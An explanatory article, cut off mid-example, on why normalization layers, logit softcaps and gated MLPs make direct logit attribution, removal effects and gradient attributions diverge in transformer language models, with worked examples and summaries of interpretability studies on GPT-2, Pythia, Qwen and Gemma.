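# How normalization, softcapping, gating and temperature break linear attributions of a model's output

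## What does it mean to divide a model's output into contributions?

Attribution means dividing a neural network's output score into parts and assigning each part to something inside the network or in its input. Researchers use it on language models to find which pieces of a model raise or lower the score of a particular next word. The simplest attributions treat the score as a sum in which, for example, one piece adds 3 points and another subtracts 1. Such a sum predicts how the score would change without a given piece only if everything between the pieces and the score is linear, meaning that it consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Much of a language model is linear, but several small operations are not, including dividing by the size of a vector, capping scores, and multiplying signals by each other, and these change what the parts of the sum mean.

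### From tokens to log-odds

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the token's embedding, and a stack of layers then updates that vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each layer computes a new vector from the current one and adds the result back in. What reaches the top of the stack is therefore a sum:

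r = e + a₁ + a₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

Here e is the embedding, the a's are the outputs of attention heads and the m's are the outputs of MLPs. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, using many small units called neurons. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A component is any part of the model whose output is added to it: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a feature that researchers have extracted from the model's activity.

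The model multiplies the final sum r by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector u_y for each token y in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, z_y = u_y · r, which is its score as a candidate for the next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Because r is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component, such as u_y · a₁ for the first head.

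Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component that raises all logits equally can contribute a lot to each one without affecting the prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) removes this shared contribution by subtracting the average unembedding vector from u_y before multiplying. Another remedy is to attribute the difference between two tokens' logits. At temperature 1, the standard softmax setting, this difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities: z_y − z_y′ = ln(p_y / p_y′). *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measures log-odds in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A difference of 2 nats means that one token is about seven times as probable as the other. The sum over components holds for logits and log-odds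 but not for probabilities, and *IG-Lens* (2026) starts from this limitation.

### Three quantities that share a name

Suppose three components, A, B and C, add the vectors a, b and c to the residual stream, and we want to explain the log-odds S = w · (a + b + c), where w is the difference between two unembedding vectors. If w · a = 3, w · b = 2 and w · c = −1, then S = 4. In this example, we can compute at least three different quantities that researchers call a "contribution".

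Direct logit attribution (DLA) reports each component's contribution to the sum, which is 3 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. A real model applies a final normalization before the unembedding. DLA freezes this normalization, meaning it treats the size the model divided by on this input as a constant.

A component's removal effect is the original score minus the score after removing the component and rerunning the operations that follow it. Without A, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the removal effect of A is 4 − 1 = 3. The same subtraction gives 2 for B and −1 for C.

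The first-order attribution multiplies each component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as that output changes. The gradient of S is w for all three components, so the products are again 3, 2 and −1.

For the three measures to agree, the score must have the form k + w · a + w · b + w · c, where the constant k and the readout vector w stay fixed when a component's output changes, and no component's output depends on another's. The measures must also share a baseline, the reference state from which contributions are measured, which is zero in the example. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that if a network's output is a sum of linear functions, one for each input, then gradient times input and the drop in output from deleting the input both equal the input multiplied by its coefficient. *Feature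 Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends this to any attribution that satisfies completeness (the parts add up to the output) and two further axioms. If the model is smooth enough, such an attribution equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for a linear function.

So the choice of method hardly matters on a linear model. It matters more when w depends on a, as it does when the model divides by the size of a stream that includes a. DLA still gives A a share of 3, because it only divides up a total that the model has already produced. But removing A now also changes the multiplier on B and C, so the score may not fall by 3.

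Removing a component also requires replacing its output with something. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares three replacements: a vector of zeros, the component's average output, and its output on unrelated text. The choice can decide the result. Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified in Qwen3-4B could do a task alone, replacing the output of every other head with its average over ordinary text. The log-odds of the right answer fell from +1.13 to −0.79, but a random set of heads of the same size gave −0.83, so the drop was not evidence against the heads they had identified. The test distinguished their heads from random ones only when they took the averages over prompts of the same kind.

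Exact removal needs a separate run of the model for each component, so the practical reason to use first-order attribution is that it takes less computation. One variant, attribution patching, estimates how the score would change if a component's output were replaced with its output on a contrasting prompt. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two outputs. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component on a pair of prompts. The estimate misses curvature, because the gradient describes how the score responds to a tiny change and replacing a whole output is a larger one. In an experiment on the small model GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order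 term to the estimate to account for curvature.

### Direct and total effects

So far we have treated the components as independent, but in a transformer every layer takes its input from the stream that earlier layers have added to. Suppose B is in a later layer than A, and contributes 2 points when A is present but would contribute 4 if A were absent. Removing A then loses A's 3 points but gains 2 from B, so the score falls only from 4 to 3. A's direct effect, along the path straight from A to the output, is 3, while its total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later layers, is 1.

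This example can be entirely linear. If the points from B follow the straight line 4 − ⅔(w · a), a gradient that runs back through B also gives A a value of 1, matching the total removal effect. Direct and total effects can therefore differ without any nonlinear operation. A gap between the removal effect and the first-order attribution does indicate one, as long as both cover the same path and use the same baseline. Total effects also need not add up to the score. Here they are 1, 2 and −1, which add up to 2, while the score is 4.

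This pattern is common in real models. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token, whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2. They call the 0.3 difference self-repair. They replaced the output of each attention head in Pythia-1B, a small research model, over a million tokens of text, and for many heads the logit fell by less than the direct effect. The relation between the direct effect and the fall in the logit varied a great deal from token to token, and for some heads with sizeable direct effects there was no clear correlation. Both later layers and the final normalization contribute to self-repair, because both respond to the removal.

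Gao and Gao measured both kinds of effect on one task. Their prompts list a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a sentence for the model to label. On these prompts, the direct contributions in Qwen3-4B add up to the model's own log-odds with a mean error of 0.045 nats. Attention in the last six layers supplies 0.66 of the average total of 0.68 nats. The heads that find the matching label look minor when judged by DLA alone, because they are in a lower band of layers that supplies only 0.14 nats.

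The intervention gave a different result. On a related set of prompts with six examples each, Gao and Gao took the outputs of twenty of these label-finding heads from a prompt that called for the opposite label and inserted them into the original run. This moved the log-odds by 1.08 nats, out of the 1.80 that separated the two prompts. When they also held the inputs of the last six layers fixed, the shift shrank to 0.39. So roughly a third of these heads' effect goes directly to the logits. The rest passes through later layers, where DLA assigns it to whichever component added it last. Gao and Gao call their exact sum an "accounting identity" and do not count it as evidence that they have found the right mechanism.

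A component can also make a large contribution without explaining why the model chose a particular name. Chen and colleagues pass DLA scores backward through GPT-2 small as it completes sentences with the one name that has occurred only once. Components in the first layer receive high scores on every prompt. On control prompts without the task, the components that earlier experiments had tied to the task drop out of the ranking much more often, while the first layer's scores hardly change. The first layer's large contributions belong in the sum, but they behave like a constant offset.

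### The origin of the additive reading

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post about the logit lens. This technique multiplies the stream by the unembedding after each of the 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 model, as if the model ended there. The results were often sensible early guesses that converged on the final prediction over the remaining layers. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

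In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split the stream into the parts that make it up. If the stream is a sum, multiplying each head's output by the unembedding gives that head's effect on the logits. They worked with toy transformers of at most two layers, without MLPs, and left normalization out of their main equations. They also proposed a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record where each head attends, then run again with those attention patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

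The method is still in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, has separate sections on the residual stream and the logit lens. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts DLA to reward models, which score answers instead of predicting tokens, and describes the result as "purely observational". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits a logit by layer, head and source token, "ignoring layer normalization".

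Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, go further and test their scores by intervention. They rank heads by how far each head's output points toward the answer token, comparing what comes from the relevant passage with what comes from the rest of the text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut a measure of answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000, while using the best rival ranking cut it only to 0.292. This is good evidence that direct contributions can identify heads that matter. But the ranking assumes a direct path to the output, and in Gemma-3-27B, one of the six models tested, disabling the heads ranked highest by attention alone did more damage.

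### The nonlinear operations in a current model

A block in a current transformer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The common form of normalization, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Most current models normalize a copy of the stream before each layer and leave the stream itself unchanged. Some, such as Google's Gemma 2, also normalize the layer's output before adding it to the stream, so a head's contribution to the stream depends on the size of the whole layer's output.

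In BERT, an older design, the normalization follows the addition, so each layer rescales everything that has accumulated. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the output of such a block still splits exactly into terms if the divisor is treated as fixed. The size of each contribution depends heavily on how much of the block is included. Other tokens account for 97% of what an average BERT attention block does at a position when measured by attention weights alone, but only 19% when the vectors' sizes, the addition and the normalization are included.

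In an attention layer, each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position it can draw on. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalize the queries and keys. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of value vectors, which are linear in the layer's input. The output is therefore linear in that input if the weights are held fixed, but the weights also depend on the input.

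The MLP layer follows, with its own normalization. In the older form, each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to a linear function of the input. Most current models use a gated form, in which the layer computes two linear functions of the input, applies a nonlinear function to one to produce the gate, and multiplies the gate by the other. Assigning a contribution to either factor requires a convention for dividing the product between them.

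After the last block, the model applies the final normalization and the unembedding, which produces the logits. A few models then apply a softcap, which replaces each logit z with k · tanh(z / k) to keep it between −k and k. Finally, the model divides the logits by a temperature and applies softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it.

An operation's position in the model determines which attributions it can disturb. Direct logit attribution takes each head's or MLP's output as the model produced it, so the attention softmax and the MLP gates do not affect the split. They matter when someone asks why a head produced that output, or how removing the head would change later layers. The final normalization, the softcap and the last softmax come after the components' outputs are summed, so every component's contribution passes through them, even one from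 the last layer.

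## What happens to contributions when the model divides by the size of its own state?

After the last block, a transformer divides the sum in its residual stream by the size of that sum. Nearly every current language model does this, so direct logit attribution has to account for this division.

### The part that folds away and the part that does not

For a vector x with d coordinates, the two common normalizations are:

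LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / ρ

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and ρ is their root mean square, √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d). The learned vectors γ and β hold a weight and an offset for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to prevent division by zero.

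Most of this is linear. Subtracting the mean μ from every coordinate is the same as multiplying x by a fixed matrix, since μ is the sum of the coordinates times 1/d. Scaling by γ is multiplication by another fixed matrix, and β is a constant. The next layer, with weight matrix W, can therefore absorb all three steps by adding Wβ to its bias, scaling the columns of W by γ, and then building the mean subtraction into W. Researchers call this folding, and it doesn't change the model's outputs. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a 2024 post by Stefan Heimersheim, notes a practical exception. The standard GPT-2 code uses one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding and has no unembedding bias, so the final norm's γ and β can't be folded in and remain as a small linear layer.

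The division does not fold, because the divisor depends on x. If every coordinate doubles, σ and ρ double too and the output stays the same, whereas the output of a linear function would double. After folding, the normalization only divides by a single number proportional to the length of the (centred) vector.

The score is S = (w · r) / f(r) plus a constant that comes from β, where w is the readout vector after folding, r is the final stream and f(r) is the divisor.

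### Freezing the divisor

Kobayashi and colleagues, who split BERT's attention blocks into terms, derived the rule that makes this possible. Suppose y = y₁ + y₂ + … is the input to a LayerNorm. The average of y is the sum of the averages of its parts, so subtracting the mean from y is the same as subtracting each part's own mean from that part. Multiplying by γ distributes over the sum as well. The result is:

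LayerNorm(y) = Σⱼ γ ⊙ (yⱼ − μⱼ) / σ(y) + β

LayerNorm divides every term by the same number, the standard deviation of the whole vector. Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of LayerNorm. The offset β belongs to none of the terms, and they leave it out of their measurements.

Direct logit attribution applies this rule to the final norm. Component c receives w · c / f(r), and these shares add up to the score exactly. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same rule to every norm in a six-layer transformer that they trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello. They point out that treating the standard deviation as a constant makes LayerNorm linear without changing its result. This is true for the run that produced the constant, but the constant is wrong for any other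 state of the stream.

The divisor is the same for every component, so it also doesn't affect how the components rank against each other on a given input. In BERT, the 19% share that Kobayashi and colleagues found for other tokens in an average attention block was 22% before they included the normalization. The divisor cancels in that ratio, so the whole drop must come from the linear parts of the normalization, which are the mean subtraction and the learned weights.

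### What removing a component changes

Suppose that some intervention changes the final stream from r to r′. The model now divides by f(r′) instead of f(r). Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separate the two consequences by adding and subtracting r′ / f(r):

r / f(r) − r′ / f(r′) = (r − r′) / f(r) + r′ · (f(r′) − f(r)) / (f(r) · f(r′))

The first term on the right is the direct term, the change that would occur if the model still divided by the old size. The second is the rescaling term, which arises because the new divisor stretches or shrinks everything that is left. Taking the dot product with w, and writing S′ for the score after the intervention, gives a simpler form:

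S − S′ = w · (r − r′) / f(r) + S′ · (f(r′) / f(r) − 1)

If the intervention removes component c, then r − r′ = c and the direct term is c's direct logit attribution (DLA). The removal effect is therefore the DLA plus a correction, which equals the remaining score multiplied by the relative change in the size of the state. For example, if the remaining score is 10 and the state becomes 5% smaller, the correction is −0.5. Chlenski and colleagues note that the correction can be nonzero even when the change is orthogonal to the readout direction.

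### A worked example

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and two components write to it, A = (6, 0) and B = (0, 8). Their sum is (6, 8), which has length 10. If the logit is 10 times the first coordinate divided by the length of the stream, it equals 10 × 6 / 10 = 6.

For DLA, we freeze the length at 10. A then gets 10 × 6 / 10 = 6, and B gets 0 because its first coordinate is 0.

To find the removal effects, we recompute the length each time. Without A, the stream is (0, 8) and the logit is 0, so removing A lowers the logit by 6. Without B, the stream is (6, 0), its length is 6 and the logit is 10 × 6 / 6 = 10. The removal effect of B is therefore 6 − 10 = −4. This effect comes entirely from rescaling, and equals the remaining score of 10 times a relative change in length of −0.4.

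The first-order attribution multiplies each component by the matching partial derivative of 10x / √(x² + y²) at the point (6, 8). The derivative is 10y² / 10³ = 0.64 with respect to x and −10xy / 10³ = −0.48 with respect to y, so the attribution is 0.64 × 6 = 3.84 for A and −0.48 × 8 = −3.84 for B.

| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Removal effect | 6 | −4 | 2 |
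| First-order attribution | 3.84 | −3.84 | 0 |

Only the DLA values add up to the logit, but they assign zero to B, even though the logit would be 10 without it. B lowers the logit only by making the stream longer, and some neurons in GPT-2 appear to regulate the model's confidence in this way. The first-order attribution for B is close to the effect of removing B. For A, it is more than a third below the removal effect, because the slope of the logit rises from 0.64 at A's full size to 1.25 as A shrinks to zero. Methods that average over many partial states, such as Shapley values, give yet another division.

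### Why the first-order attributions cancel

The zero in the last row would appear for every logit on every input, apart from the effect of the tiny constant under the square root. If we multiply the whole stream by 1.01, its length grows by the same factor, so the logit stays at 6. The logit's derivative in the direction of the stream must therefore be zero. Because the components sum to the stream, their first-order attributions sum to the gradient's dot product with the stream, which is zero.

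The same reasoning gives a formula for each component. Differentiating (w · r) / f(r) and multiplying by c yields:

first-order attribution of c = DLA of c − S · (c · r) / |r|²

The fraction (c · r) / |r|² is the part of the stream's squared length that c accounts for. Each component's contribution is reduced by its fraction of the score. These fractions add up to 1, so the reductions add up to the entire score. In the example, A accounts for 36 of the 100 and B for 64, so A gets 6 − 0.36 × 6 = 3.84 and B gets 0 − 0.64 × 6 = −3.84.

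Multiplying gradients by component outputs at the end of a normalized model therefore always gives products that sum to zero instead of the logit. If the divisor is frozen before differentiating, the gradient is w / f(r) and the products are the DLA values, which sum to the logit. However, B's attribution then goes back to zero.

The missing gradient also matters in training. According to *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026), the final norm anchors the scale of the stream by removing gradients along the stream's own direction. Without this anchor, the usual training loss keeps pushing the logits higher, because larger logits make a correct prediction more confident.

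### How large is the gap in a real model?

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared DLA with removal in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They computed every attention head's DLA on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens each. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the final norm and recorded the change in the logit. All other components kept their original outputs, so only the norm could make the two numbers differ.

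DLA and removal differ here by exactly the rescaling term. The average gap between them was 49% of the average effect of removing a head, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

Baroni and colleagues then took the division out of the model. They replaced σ in one norm with a constant, its average over a batch of training text, and trained the model for a few steps to let it adapt before moving to the next norm. They started with the norms before the MLPs, then did those that feed the queries and keys, those that feed the values, and finally the norm before the unembedding. Removing all of them at once broke the model beyond repair. A penalty during training kept the size of the stream similar from token to token. For GPT-2 Small, this took 300 training steps of about half a million tokens each.

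In the resulting model, the gap between DLA and removal was 0.00%. Division by a constant is linear, so the gap had to be zero, and the result is mainly a check on the code. A control model that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning but kept its norms had a gap of 58%, so the extra training alone did not eliminate the gap.

Removing the norms made the model only slightly worse. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss on text from a collection called The Pile. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the actual next token.

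| Model | Original | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.086 means that the model gives the right token about 8% less probability, as a geometric average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. These figures exclude passages with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning text. When Baroni and colleagues included such passages, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without norms rose to 130, against 2.4 for the original. Three passages caused nearly all of the increase, with losses in the millions on some tokens. A norm limits how large the logits can get by fixing the length of the vector passed to the unembedding, whereas a constant divisor sets no such limit.

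The new models also differ internally from the old ones. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token of a text grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. In the version without norms, its length stays between about 300 and 500. That version's predictions are also more confident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in treating these models as stand-ins for the originals. This caution is justified because an exact attribution in the new model describes a slightly different network.

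The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports the same increase of about 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, but it concludes only that these particular models can do without LayerNorm at inference. The earlier abstract had concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues list the cause of the overconfidence and the extension to larger models as open questions. The push toward larger logits described in *Gated Removal of Normalization* may partly explain the overconfidence. That paper also removes norms from GPT-2, by gradually turning each one into a fixed rescaling during training, and reports up to 1.22 times the original inference speed.

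### Attribution patching did not improve

Baroni and colleagues also expected attribution patching to be more accurate in models without norms. The gradient through a norm is zero along the state's own direction, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect of swapping one output for another leaves out the part of the swap that lies in that direction. This is correct if the swap takes the stream from (6, 8) to (3, 4), because the logit does not change. But if the swap is large and also changes the stream's direction, the estimate can be far off because it ignores the change in length.

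They tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They swapped the entire residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to do especially badly, and compared its estimates with the true effects. Averaged over layers, the error was 0.026 higher in the model without norms than in the fine-tuned control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers, so removing the norms made no detectable difference.

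They attribute the remaining error to other nonlinear operations, which is plausible. The norm is the only nonlinear step between the final stream and a logit, so removing it makes DLA exact. Between an early block and a logit, there are also attention softmaxes and MLPs, and their error is apparently large enough to hide the norms' share. However, the test covers a single task on the smallest GPT-2, and it swaps whole states. It doesn't measure how much the final norm contributes to the error for a single head in a late layer, which has few other nonlinear steps after it.

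### Why another study found a much smaller effect

Chlenski and colleagues also measured the rescaling term in current open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how the log-odds between the two answers changed. The rescaling term was only 6.0–16.2% as large as the direct term, and it opposed the direct term in about half the cases. Its size showed no clear trend in models with at least 3 billion parameters.

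The percentages are not directly comparable, because Baroni and colleagues divide by the full removal effect and Chlenski and colleagues divide by the direct term. If the direct term is 3 and the rescaling term is −1, the removal effect is 2, and the size of the rescaling term is 50% of the removal effect but 33% of the direct term. In the example with A and B, where rescaling adds to the total size of the effects, it is 40% of the removal effect and 67% of the direct term.

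The choice of score probably matters more. The rescaling term is proportional to the score that remains after the removal, and a single logit can include a large offset that all tokens share. Suppose a head has a DLA of 0.5 and removing it shrinks the stream by 2%. If the remaining logit is 10, the rescaling term is −0.2 and the removal effect is 0.3. If every logit were 90 higher, the probabilities would be the same, but the remaining logit would be 100, the rescaling term −2 and the removal effect −1.5. This 1.8-point drop is the same for every token, so it has no influence on the prediction.

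Log-odds don't have this problem, and neither do logits centred by subtracting their average. Baroni and colleagues describe their score as the logit of the correct token and do not mention centring. If they did not centre, some of the 49% reflects an offset that does not affect the model's predictions.

The interventions also differ. Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model changes the outputs of many components at once, so the direct term is large, and the new final stream is a complete state of ordinary length. Subtracting a single head's output leaves an incomplete sum. Rushing and Nanda observed that most heads have very little direct effect on most tokens, but these heads still add some length to the stream. For such heads, which resemble B in the example, rescaling can account for most of the effect of the subtraction.

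So neither percentage is a general error rate for DLA. An analyst who applies DLA to log-odds in a current model would want to know each head's rescaling term for those log-odds, which neither percentage gives. To find it, the analyst only has to subtract the head's output from the final stream and recompute one divisor, without running the model again.

### Self-repair through the norm

The rescaling term also explains part of self-repair, the shortfall between a head's direct effect and the drop in the score after its removal. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it, but found that the final norm produces a good part by itself. Their formula rearranges the identity above so that it starts from the old logit:

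change in logit = (f(r) / f(r′) − 1) · old logit + (f(r) / f(r′)) · change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head makes the stream shorter, f(r) / f(r′) is greater than 1, and the norm amplifies what is left. For a token with a high logit, this offsets some of the drop in the logit caused by removing the head.

Removing c shortens the stream whenever c · r is more than half of |c|², which means that c points closely enough in the direction of the total. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because components tend to point in similar directions, especially on tokens that a head strongly predicts. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average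 output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

Small changes in the divisor can matter. A ratio of 1.02 raises a logit difference of 10 to 10.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect significant when it is above about 1.

In Pythia-160M, the attention layer and the MLP of each block work in parallel on the same input, so a head in the last block is followed only by the final norm. Any self-repair there must come from the norm. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in such a head. When they replaced the head's output with zeros, the correct token's logit sometimes went up, even though the head had been raising it. This can happen when a component contributes a little in the readout direction and a lot to the state's length.

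Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, the norm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This number is fragile because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect, and shares are clipped to between 0% and 100%. Without these two steps the averages become too extreme to interpret, and they describe the result as an indication of direction, not a precise value. The offset problem does not affect it, because they centred their logits. They also note that the mechanism works the same way with RMSNorm.

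Rushing and Nanda conclude that this part of the "repair" is more likely a side effect of how removing a component changes the length of the stream than something the model has learned to do to compensate for damage. Later measurements by Chlenski and colleagues fit that reading. When they deleted sentences from the prompt instead of removing components, rescaling opposed the direct term only about half of the time, so it did not systematically compensate for the change.

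To keep the norm from distorting such experiments, Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing outputs with zeros or freezing the norm during the removal. If only the norm follows a head, freezing it makes the removal effect equal the DLA again. The effect then measures the head's own contribution in the readout direction, but no longer predicts what the model would output without the head.

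### Norms inside the blocks

In most current models, a normalization layer also precedes every attention layer and every MLP. Removing an early component therefore changes the divisor in all later layers, and Baroni and colleagues point out that this connects each component to almost every component after it. A later layer's output may change even if that layer reads nothing from the direction the component wrote to.

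Researchers who trace connections between layers usually freeze these divisors too, as He and colleagues do to explain attention scores. With the divisors frozen, the query and the key are each linear in the stream they come from, so their dot product splits exactly into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position.

Models such as Qwen3 complicate this by applying an additional RMSNorm to the queries and keys, called query-key normalization. Apart from the learned weights, the score is then the cosine of the angle between the query and the key, times a constant. The split into pairs is still exact if we freeze the lengths of both vectors, but freezing only the norm at the layer's input is no longer enough. The divisor of that earlier norm cancels out of the scores, because it scales the whole query or key and the second norm undoes the scaling.

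If we do not freeze the lengths, removing a component from the stream affects queries and keys differently. A query is the same for all positions that the head can attend to, so a change in its length rescales all of the head's scores together and makes its attention sharper or flatter. A change in a key's length affects only one position's score. When the lengths are not frozen, the first-order attributions of a query's parts to any single score also add up to zero, as in the A and B example, and so do those of a key's parts. None of this changes the direct logit attribution of the head's output, which takes the attention weights as given.

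Other designs, such as BERT, put the norm after the layer, so a vector from the first block passes through every later norm on its way to the output. If all the divisors are frozen, its final contribution is still exact, because a chain of fixed linear maps is linear. But the divisions compound, so ten norms that each divide by 1.2 shrink the vector to about a sixth of its original size, ignoring the learned weights. Two components of equal length from different blocks can therefore contribute very different amounts to the output, and removing the earlier one changes every divisor that follows.

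Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each attention layer, so each head's contribution depends on the other heads in the layer. Suppose a layer has two heads, A and B, and adds a vector in the direction (0.6, 0.8), with A supplying the first component and B the second. Without B, the layer would add a vector of the same length in the direction (1, 0). A's contribution would grow by two thirds even though A computes exactly what it did before, which is self-repair within a single layer. DLA for the whole layer needs no extra step because it can start from the normalized output, but dividing that output among the heads requires freezing the output norm's divisor as well.

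For gradient methods, it matters whether attributions in such a layer are measured before or after the layer's output norm. Scaling up all the heads by the same factor does not change what the layer adds to the stream, so the heads' first-order attributions before the norm must sum to zero for every later score, even if the layer is essential to the prediction. The sum can be nonzero when the attributions are measured after the norm.

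## What does a cap on the logits do to contributions?

A few language models softcap their logits before the final softmax. Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits the logit from before the cap into contributions, but the model's probabilities depend on the logit after the cap.

### The cap and its slope

A softcap turns a raw logit z into the capped logit

g(z) = k · tanh(z / k)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so the capped logit always lies between −k and k. Near zero the cap changes almost nothing, since g(z) is about z − z³ / (3k²). Further out it flattens. Its slope, which is the amount that one extra raw point adds to the capped logit, is

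g′(z) = 1 − (g(z) / k)²

With k = 30, some values are:

| Raw logit | Capped logit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.65 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 17.48 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 22.85 | 0.42 |
| 45 | 27.15 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 28.92 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 29.85 | 0.01 |

The cap saturates gradually. Its slope falls to one half at a raw logit of about 26 and to one tenth at about 55.

Because tanh is an increasing function, the cap on the final logits never changes how the tokens rank. A model that always picks the top token would write the same text without the cap. The cap does change how confident the model is, since no two capped logits can differ by more than 2k.

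### Where caps come from and who uses them

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the models of that name, credits the method to *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which Bello and colleagues trained networks to solve problems such as finding a short route through many cities. *RLOR* (2023), a software framework for such problems, describes the steps for a pointer network, which builds its answer by choosing one item at a time. The network scores every item, passes the scores through C · tanh, masks the items it may not choose, and applies softmax. The remaining scores can differ by at most 2C, so the network never becomes completely certain and keeps trying alternatives while it learns.

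Gemma 2 caps the attention scores in every layer to between −50 and 50, and the final logits to between −30 and 30.

In language models, a cap on the logits is meant to keep training stable. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) describe how logits can grow without limit during pretraining, often near the end, and ruin an expensive run. They trace this growth to the unembedding vectors, which drift away from zero together. A cap limits the logits without stopping the drift. The same is true of z-loss, a training penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which the OLMo and Chameleon developers used. Stollenwerk and colleagues propose removing the drift by subtracting the average unembedding vector after every training step.

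They tested these remedies on models with 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained at seven learning rates. As the learning rate rose, models without a remedy diverged first. Some with z-loss also diverged, but none with a cap or centring did. With no remedy, the largest model's loss averaged over learning rates was 0.412 above the best loss. The gap was 0.073 with a cap and 0.061 with centring. The best loss was almost the same with or without a remedy. These are small models, but the result matters for attribution because centring during training gives about the same stability as a cap and leaves the path from the final norm to the logits linear.

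Caps on the final logits are uncommon. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study fourteen models, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Only the Gemma 2 model caps its logits. Google replaced soft-capping with query-key normalization in Gemma 3, its 2025 successor to Gemma 2. Gemma 2 still matters to interpretability researchers because several of their public tools and trained feature sets are built around it.

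The attention caps don't affect the DLA of a head's output, but they do matter for explaining why a head attends to a certain position. In Gemma 2, attention scores can be split exactly into contributions from pairs of features only before the cap is applied. Raising a head's scores equally at all positions wouldn't change where it attends if there were no cap, but with a cap it pushes the scores toward the flat part of the cap's curve and makes the attention more even.

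### Three contributions under a cap

Suppose three components, A, B and C, contribute +40, +20 and −30 to a raw logit, and k = 30. We freeze the final norm to isolate the effect of the cap. The raw logit is 30, and the cap reduces it to 22.85.

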